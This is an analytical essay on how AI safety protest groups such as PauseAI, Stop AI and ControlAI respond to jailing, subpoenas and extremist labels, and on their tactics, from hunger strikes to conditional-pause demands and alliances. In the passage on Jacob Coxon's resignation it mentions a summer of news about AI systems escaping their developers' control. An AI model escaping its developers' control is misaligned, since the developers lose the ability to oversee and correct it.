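Climate groups are closer to Stop AI in their tactics, and governments mostly punish them through the courts. *Britain's Political Prisoners*, a report by academics at Queen Mary University of London and the campaign group Defend Our Juries, counted 286 cases since 2019 in which climate and Palestine protesters went to prison. *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) reports that the 256 cases with verified figures added up to 136 years of jail time, or about six months each.

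The British public doesn't seem to find the jailing of climate protesters very unjust, at least in the best-known cases. In September 2024 a judge sent two Just Stop Oil members to prison, one for two years and the other for 20 months, for throwing soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. In YouGov's *But what forms of climate protest would the public find acceptable?*, 37% of Britons called the sentences about right and 36% called them too soft. Even among people who thought the government was doing too little about climate change, 58% gave one of those two answers.

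People are more lenient toward protesters when the question is general than when it concerns a particular act. The University of Bristol's *New survey reveals British public generally think disruptive, non-violent protesters should not be imprisoned* describes a 2023 poll in which 13% of those who ranked the environment among the country's top three issues wanted prison for nonviolent but disruptive protesters, compared with 36% of everyone else. A movement that expects sympathy because people oppose jailing protesters in principle may not get it once those people hear what its members did.

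Sprengholz and Meier (2024), in *Radical Climate Movements*, tested the effect of a harsh response. In November 2023 they asked 1,132 German adults to read about the Last Generation, a group that blocked roads and sprayed paint on monuments. Half then read that politicians had condemned the group and that a court had jailed a member for eight months. The other half read about sympathetic politicians and dropped charges. Each participant then decided how to split €100 between themselves and the group, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen decision.

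Reading about harsh treatment didn't increase donations, even among people who wanted stricter climate policies. Among people who thought the policies already went too far, it slightly reduced them. Donations were high only among people who thought the treatment was both strict and inappropriate, and few people held both views. Of those who wanted stricter policies and saw the treatment as strict, only 39% considered it inappropriate. This supports the idea that suppression backfires only when people see it as unjust, and suggests that news of a sentence rarely makes them see it that way when the group is unpopular.

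Committed activists may react differently from the public. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed 1,375 people on the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for civil disobedience. A third said they had been under surveillance, 13% had been arrested and 1% jailed. Those who had experienced more repression were more willing to take part in illegal protests, such as roadblocks, even after the researchers accounted for how often people had protested before. Lower fear explained a small part of this link.

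People who expected repression felt more anger and contempt toward the authorities, but also more fear. Anger and contempt were associated with greater willingness to protest illegally, and fear with less. *A fight against all odds* reports similar results from two experiments with invented news articles about restrictions on climate protest. The articles made readers angrier, and anger increased their willingness to act, but the articles had no direct effect on what readers intended to do.

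The Extinction Rebellion survey probably overstates how much repression motivates activists. Fewer than 1% of the people the researchers invited ended up in the sample, and anyone who had left the mailing list out of fear wasn't invited. The median age was 63, and retired people have no job to lose. Among younger activists, those with more experience of repression were less willing to join lawful protests. Willingness to block a road may also lead to repression, rather than result from it, because police arrest people who block roads.

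### Why the findings conflict

Studies of repression reach different conclusions even about similar cases. Sprengholz and Meier cite research in which imprisonment increased protest in East Germany, and other research in which repression weakened the Black Panther Party in Baltimore. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between movements and governments, but much of it comes from how researchers find and compare cases.

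Authorities often act when a movement is growing fast enough to worry them. Suppose a group of 1,000 people is growing by 20% a month, and a crackdown cuts the rate to 10%. Three months later the group has 1,331 members, and it looks as if the crackdown backfired, but without it the group would have had 1,728. If police clear a camp that people were already leaving, it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the police ended the protest.

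*Dynamics of political protests*, which covers protests in many countries from 1990 to 2014, finds that states tend to respond with coercion when they would lose a lot by giving in. Protesters who face force are therefore often asking for something they were unlikely to get anyway, so if they fail, people may wrongly attribute the failure to the force.

Officials also try to foresee backfire. *Anticipating backfire*, a thesis on nonviolent protest, argues that leaders decide whether to repress a protest based partly on the protesters' tactics and who takes part. In 1930 the viceroy of India, Lord Irwin, wrote to his father that he was anxious to avoid arresting Gandhi, because it would offend many people who disagreed with Gandhi's policies. If officials hold back whenever they expect outrage, the repression most likely to backfire never happens, and researchers see mainly the repression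 that officials thought was safe.

Hess and Martin cite a study of the Iranian revolution to suggest that repression may reduce protest at first but increase it later, once people have had time to talk and organize. A study that ends after a month could therefore find that repression deterred protest, even if it backfired over the whole year.

Researchers take many of their cases from newspapers, which report a shooting but rarely a refused permit or a grant that a foundation did not renew. Hess and Martin cite evidence that violence against peaceful protesters can strengthen a movement, while legal and institutional measures tend to weaken it. Martin adds that researchers have paid little attention to governments that disrupt a movement before it starts. If quiet measures work best because hardly anyone hears about them, the published record will overstate how often repression backfires.

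### Four AI cases

Only one of the four best-known attempts to restrain AI critics, the spending against Bores, has left measurable evidence that might amount to backfire.

| | Did people learn of it? | Did they see it as unjust? | Evidence of backfire | Claims from one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaufmyn's jailing** | Yes, in several countries | Supporters and a human rights group did | Press coverage only | She is the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk" |
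| **OpenAI's subpoenas** | Yes, about two months later | Several lawyers and a senior OpenAI employee did | Press coverage and criticism from inside OpenAI | OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics |
| **The extremist label** | Partly, once journalists obtained the documents | Civil liberties lawyers did | None | Police are exaggerating the threat |
| **Spending against Bores** | Yes, nationally | Many voters dislike AI money in politics | About $15 million in support for him, but he lost | The spending drew attention to AI |

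Wynd Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail if it helped spread Stop AI's warnings, and her sentence did bring coverage. Democracy Now! followed her statement from jail with a much longer interview with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who called for governments to criminalize building superintelligence. Her sentence therefore also gave airtime to a lobbying group that doesn't use blockades. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, reports that the Human Rights Research Center condemned the sentence and that supporters compared Kaufmyn to Rosa Parks. Most Black bus riders in Montgomery were boycotting the buses within days of Parks's arrest in 1955, whereas turnout for Kaufmyn stayed at about 20 from trial to sentence. No figures for donations or new members have come to light.

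The sense of injustice was probably weak outside the movement, because police had offered to let her protest on the sidewalk, a jury had convicted her, and she served only about a week. Her jailing also does not explain the growth of AI protest afterwards. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described a wave of demonstrations months before her sentence, some of them over OpenAI's work for the military. Sign-ups to PauseAI UK surged a few weeks after she left jail, but this followed alarming news about AI itself.

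OpenAI's subpoenas were more likely to backfire, because the recipients hadn't broken any law and some of the demands were hard to defend. A 2006 article by Martin and Truda Gray describes five earlier defamation suits that backfired. Joshua Achiam's public objection is the strongest evidence that the subpoenas did too, since he worked for OpenAI. But the publicity came too late to affect SB 53 and didn't stop the restructuring. Neither Encode nor The Midas Project is known to have gained donors because of the subpoenas.

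The extremist label is the hardest to assess. It built up through many documents that the public wasn't meant to see, so there was no single event for people to react to. AI groups did face public suspicion after the attack on Sam Altman's house, but many people would think questions were reasonable then. Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI had to distance themselves from the suspect. There is no sign that either group gained support from the scrutiny.

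The spending against Bores prompted spending on the other side. Sledge writes that Public First, which launched to counter Leading the Future, comfortably outspent that network in Bores's race. Sledge also found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and suggests that the New York primary may have led the industry to seek less attention. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen instead argues that AI companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and AI systems they hadn't asked for. If so, the networks would have had to retreat even without attacking Bores. Public First's money is better evidence that the attacks backfired, but only to the extent that donors gave because of them. Anthropic, its largest known backer, already wanted stricter rules than the industry's main network did.

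## How AI safety activists have adapted

Activists can't count on suppression to backfire, so AI safety groups have responded by tightening their rules, trying riskier tactics, rewriting their demands and looking for allies. Some of these changes conflict. For example, a group that wants meetings with legislators has good reason to keep its distance from people who chain doors shut.

### Rules on violence and lawbreaking

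PauseAI's rules mainly protect it from being labeled extremist. It forbids violence and lawbreaking, and Goldman reports that it vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. Anyone can join its public Discord server, but PauseAI US organizes in separate channels and requires onboarding before giving anyone a role. After the attack on Sam Altman's house, Holly Elmore could therefore say that the suspect "didn't get any further" than the public server.

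The rules have drawbacks. When Elmore threw out Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, PauseAI lost two very committed activists, who then founded a group with a confusingly similar name. Vetting is also slow. At 15 minutes each, checking 20,000 sign-ups would take 5,000 hours, or 250 hours for each of the roughly 20 people who regularly worked behind the scenes for PauseAI UK. A fast-growing group can realistically vet only those who want a role, so most of its supporters will go unvetted.

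Activists control their messaging partly in response to critics like Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, Ball complained after the attack that he had been called a mass murderer for writing about existential risk, and he thought such language was typical of PauseAI and Stop AI's part of the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that speech about important matters shouldn't be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". PauseAI can agree with Yudkowsky about warnings of extinction and still remove volunteers who abuse people like Ball, but it can't control what unaffiliated people post online.

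Stop AI removed both of its founders in 2025 and lost a lot of experience as a result. One of them, Reichstadter, had been doing civil disobedience for years and had climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. But the removals also allowed the current leaders to say truthfully in April 2026 that neither man belonged to the group.

It is hard to know whether such rules prevent violence, because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. Expelling someone may even make an attack harder to prevent, because the group loses contact with them. Kirchner's colleagues were able to warn the police about him because they knew him well.

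### Hunger strikes

The labs have mostly ignored protests, and a hunger strike is an attempt to make protest harder to ignore. It also gives police and courts little to act on, because refusing food isn't a crime and doesn't block an entrance.

In September 2025, Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, while Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to stop. The other two continued longer, but neither company met their demands.

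Some people on the movement's forums had expected this. A hunger strike can work by forcing the target to give in or by attracting attention, but they thought one person's fast would never make a company of that size change its plans, and that the news would mostly reach people who already agreed. They also worried that praising the strikers would encourage others to risk their lives without thinking carefully about whether it would help.

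Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026, a few days after the company's stock market debut. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that he wants Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Several people joined him in skipping a Thanksgiving meal. He was on day ten when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) covered the strike on December 2. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), Callender argued that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go for 40 days or more. He planned to move on to OpenAI afterward.

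Callender's hunger strike works only if people hold Anthropic responsible for his health. Many famous hunger strikers were prisoners, whose jailers were clearly responsible for them. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death in British custody in 1981. The British government refused to give in during the strike, but it granted much of what the prisoners wanted soon afterwards, and their deaths brought the republican movement many new supporters. Anthropic can more easily deny responsibility by telling the public that Callender is free to go home and eat.

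Callender has also made his strike easy for Anthropic to end. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and would stop if the company met any one of them. One is that it show every user a warning that "AI might kill everyone". This would concede fairly little, since Anthropic's chief executive signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023. The company could neutralize the strike by showing the warning and still keep training models. But a striker whose demands are all impossible can only give up or die, and the warning might reach more people than another month of fasting.

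### The argument over civil disobedience

Pho describes a gap between what AI safety advocates say about the urgency of the danger and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Some advocates think the movement should close this gap by breaking the law more often.

In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) defends disruptive protest and says many people think Wynd Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing. Holdo quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, who found it absurd that a 69-year-old woman went to jail for peaceful protest while executives who admit their products may cause human extinction did not. The law treats them differently because blocking a door is a crime and training a dangerous model generally isn't. Tegmark's comparison is an argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that blockades will help to change it.

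The urgency of the danger doesn't show that blockades help. Suppose lawful campaigning has a 5% chance of winning a pause. Someone who expects extinction has a very strong reason to support blockades if they raise that chance to 6%, and an equally strong reason to oppose them if they lower it to 4%. The two sides of this debate can agree about the danger and still disagree about how the public and legislators react to blockades. Research on radical flanks gives some support to both.

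The biggest rise in public attention so far followed a lawful act. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge after Jacob Coxon announced on September 9 that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, which probably made the warning more convincing. The surge also had other causes, including calls for a slowdown from the labs' chief executives and a summer of news about AI systems escaping their developers' control. Very few activists work at a frontier lab, so few could repeat Coxon's resignation.

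The reluctance Pho describes may also be practical. Kaufmyn was retired, but many people in AI safety are young and hope to work in government or research, where a criminal record could hurt them. A movement that depended on blockades would have to recruit different people.

### A pause that depends on the other labs

Labs often say that stopping alone would only let their rivals overtake them. Activists have responded by proposing a conditional pause, in which each lab would promise to stop if the others do. Marchers in San Francisco asked for a version of this in March 2026.

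A simple game with invented numbers shows how it is supposed to work. Each cell gives the value of an outcome to one of two labs:

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **This lab races** | 4 | 1 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1, although both would prefer to pause and get 3. If both promise to pause if the other does, and can check on each other, neither can race for long while the other pauses. The only lasting outcomes are then that both pause or both race. Signing the promise is also safe, because a lab can keep working until the other one signs.

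The promise's main weakness is checking, because a lab that can train a model secretly still gets a payoff of 4 and so has a reason to sign and cheat. The promise also gets harder to trigger as more labs have to join. If six labs each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Leaving out the most reluctant lab would make an agreement easier to reach but would leave a competitor free to race ahead. A lab that expects the condition never to be met can also sign for the good publicity and change nothing, which would be a form of forestalling. To prevent this, activists need a promise that names the labs, sets a deadline and specifies who will do the checking.

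Lab leaders have moved somewhat closer to the idea of a pause. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told an interviewer in January 2026 that he thought he would support one if every other company and country joined. In June, according to Transformer, Anthropic argued that it should be possible to slow or temporarily halt frontier development worldwide. By mid-September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow down, though ABC News warned in the headline of *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting this into practice would be harder. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the start of a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, and talks between AI companies about auditing each other.

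A conditional pause would need mutual audits and an understanding with China, among other things. It is unclear how much credit the activists deserve, because the summer's dangerous incidents and Coxon's resignation also put pressure on the labs. But executives could publicly agree with the conditional demand more easily than with a demand to shut down their companies.

### A ban on self-improving AI

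Some protesters have concentrated on demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. The ban would leave most uses of AI alone, so people who would never support a general pause might accept it. The demand is also timely. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the research organization METR estimated that the pace of AI improvements at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's development.

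But the ban's scope is hard to define. Davis calls recursive self-improvement a theoretical point at which AI begins improving itself, while METR's estimate suggests that a milder form is already under way. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop much of what the labs now do, which makes it nearly as ambitious as a pause. A ban on fully automated research would be easier to pass, but a lab could get around it by having one employee approve every step. A useful rule would have to fall between these two.

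A company can also more easily appear to meet a narrow demand, for example with a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a discouraging precedent, because testing increased after it. If legislators pass a weak ban on AI self-improvement, campaigners may find it harder to interest people in a pause.

### Boycotts, unions and other allies

AI safety groups are small, and their opponents have a lot of money. Allies can add people, but each wants something slightly different.

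During the QuitGPT boycott, far more people than usual deleted the ChatGPT app after OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. People who were angry with OpenAI could call that a success, but PauseAI wants every frontier lab to stop, and the boycott mostly moved customers from one lab to another.

Unions have members, money and bargaining experience, but they exist to protect jobs and working conditions. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that limited how studios could use AI. This was a real gain for the writers, but it did not address the risk of extinction. A union that marches alongside safety groups may reasonably stop once employers offer its members a good deal.

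General campaign groups have also taken up the pause. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the European Union to work toward a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until companies can prove to independent evaluators that they are safe. It also asks for stronger data protection, legal liability for AI companies, and AI that serves human flourishing instead of investors' profits. The petition presents the idea of a pause to people who have probably never heard of PauseAI. But European politicians could meet several of the other demands and say they had listened, without acting on the pause.

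Broader demands don't always attract bigger crowds. Mills reports that on December 5, 2026, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through central London to call for AI regulation and a halt to data center expansion. Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had attracted about 1,000 people with its narrower demand for a moratorium on advanced AI. This is weak evidence, because crowd estimates are unreliable and the groups may have put different amounts of work into their events, but it gives PauseAI no reason to think it must broaden its demand to grow.

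### Data center opponents

Opponents of data centers have won far more than AI safety protesters have. In November 2026, according to Gage, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) noted that Gina Hinojosa defeated Texas Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity.

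Labs need data centers to train models, so local votes against building them could slow AI development even if no voter was thinking about extinction. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another or abroad, and a lab short of computing power can prioritize training over other uses.

The alliance is also fragile. Residents mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and a developer can deal with these by paying for its own power plant or using less water. If that satisfied them, safety groups would lose them as allies even though no lab had made a safer model. Few voters treat AI as their main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll in which less than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote.

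Gage separates AI safety advocates from "AI populists", who object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself. If the government took over a frontier lab and kept building superintelligence for the public's benefit, many populists would be pleased, but PauseAI would be horrified. The two groups can work together against a company's next data center, but they have quite different plans for the company.

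So far these alliances don't seem to have diluted the safety groups' own demands. PauseAI still asks for a pause, and some of its allies now do too. The risk will grow once there is something to bargain over. Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats who won in November to split over AI. Their leaders may look for a bill they can all support, such as one on electricity prices, and then tell voters they have dealt with AI. The nuclear freeze movement lost supporters in a similar way. Safety groups could reduce this risk by agreeing with their allies in advance on the minimum they would all accept. A bill that gives the allies what they want but leaves out frontier safety would test the coalition.

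### ControlAI's work with lawmakers

ControlAI tries to match the industry's lobbying by briefing legislators one at a time and asking them to support its campaign publicly. Connor Leahy, who runs its US operation, told Democracy Now! that lack of awareness is the main obstacle, because most of the people he talks to in Congress haven't heard about the risks of AI and are often very concerned when they do.

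By May 2025 ControlAI had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers, and by that December more than 100 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. These results are easier to count than a crowd, but they may overstate ControlAI's influence, because politicians risk very little by signing a statement and those who agree to a briefing may have been sympathetic already. Comparing the later speeches and votes of briefed legislators with those of similar colleagues who weren't briefed would show more clearly what the meetings achieve.

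Like any group with access, ControlAI risks getting recognition but no gains. It has some protection because Leahy publicly makes its demand to criminalize superintelligence, so everyone could see if ControlAI dropped that demand to keep its meetings.

The group also pays popular video creators to explain the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Views don't show that anyone changed their mind, and the method needs steady funding.

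The newspaper describes these videos as a change of strategy for the movement. For a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and many of the people trained through that effort went to work at the labs, in universities or in government. A public campaign is harder for the labs to absorb because they can't hire everyone it reaches.

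### Stop every lab, or help the most careful one?

A disagreement about strategy became public in November 2026. *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of November 10, described it as a choice between two goals (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). One is to convince AI developers to stop advancing their models' capabilities. The other is to ensure that the developers considered most responsible are in the lead, which in practice usually means Anthropic.

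The center has itself taken a side. Eight days later, just before Anthropic's stock market debut, it signed and led the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that the company warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

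The case for helping the most careful lab assumes that other labs will build these systems anyway. It then matters a lot who is ahead, because a careful leader can use its lead for safety research before going further. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) opposes the strategy but lists other points in its favor. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* mentions the further argument that a careful leader makes an eventual pause more likely.

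Protest may also put the most pressure on the wrong company, because a lab that markets itself on safety has the most to lose when activists call it reckless. If Anthropic slowed down under this pressure and its rivals didn't, the protesters would have helped the labs they trust least.

The best reply is that a lead may be too short to be useful. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month. If making the next model safe takes six months of research, a lab that pauses with a one-month lead must either resume with five months of work undone or let a rival overtake it, unless the others pause too. So if safety is hard, a strategy of helping one lab lead still needs a joint pause, and the race for the lead makes rivals less willing to agree to one. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the leader is sincere. Transformer quotes a comment that actions taken "from sincere safety concern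 often look exactly like" those of a company entrenching its power.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how hard the technical problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company looks great if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, and things look grim for everyone if the problem is well beyond them. People who agree about everything Anthropic has done can still disagree about whether to help it. They may also disagree about whether governments could enforce a joint pause, which would matter even if the technical problem were very hard.

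The strategy of helping one lab carries a greater risk of absorption. It gives activists a principled reason to take a job at Anthropic, defend the weaker bills it supports and save their criticism for its rivals, even if no one offers them anything. From outside, this can look the same as co-optation. Money will add to the risk. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes Anton Leicht's warning that newly rich lab employees would soon look for policy work to fund, and that AI safety should diversify its funding before then. Groups that want every lab to stop face less risk of absorption, but they may lack people who know how the labs work.

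People can work at an AI lab and still speak publicly about slowing AI down. In March 2026, Carlsmith published a long essay on the subject, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, while working at Anthropic, though not on its behalf. The essay treats the ability to restrain development as one of three things that safe progress depends on, along with safety research and the ability to measure risk. This falls well short of calling for a pause now, but it keeps the idea under discussion inside the company.

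People who want to help the most careful lab could protect themselves by writing down in advance what it must do to keep their support, such as how much of its lead it must use for safety, which bills it must back and which broken promises would make them leave. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional promise to pause would have been a useful test of such a list. Both sides could also ask Anthropic to agree to pause if other named labs do too, with outside checks. If it refused, supporters who expect it to use its lead for safety should want to know why, since a leading lab would keep its lead if everyone stopped at once.
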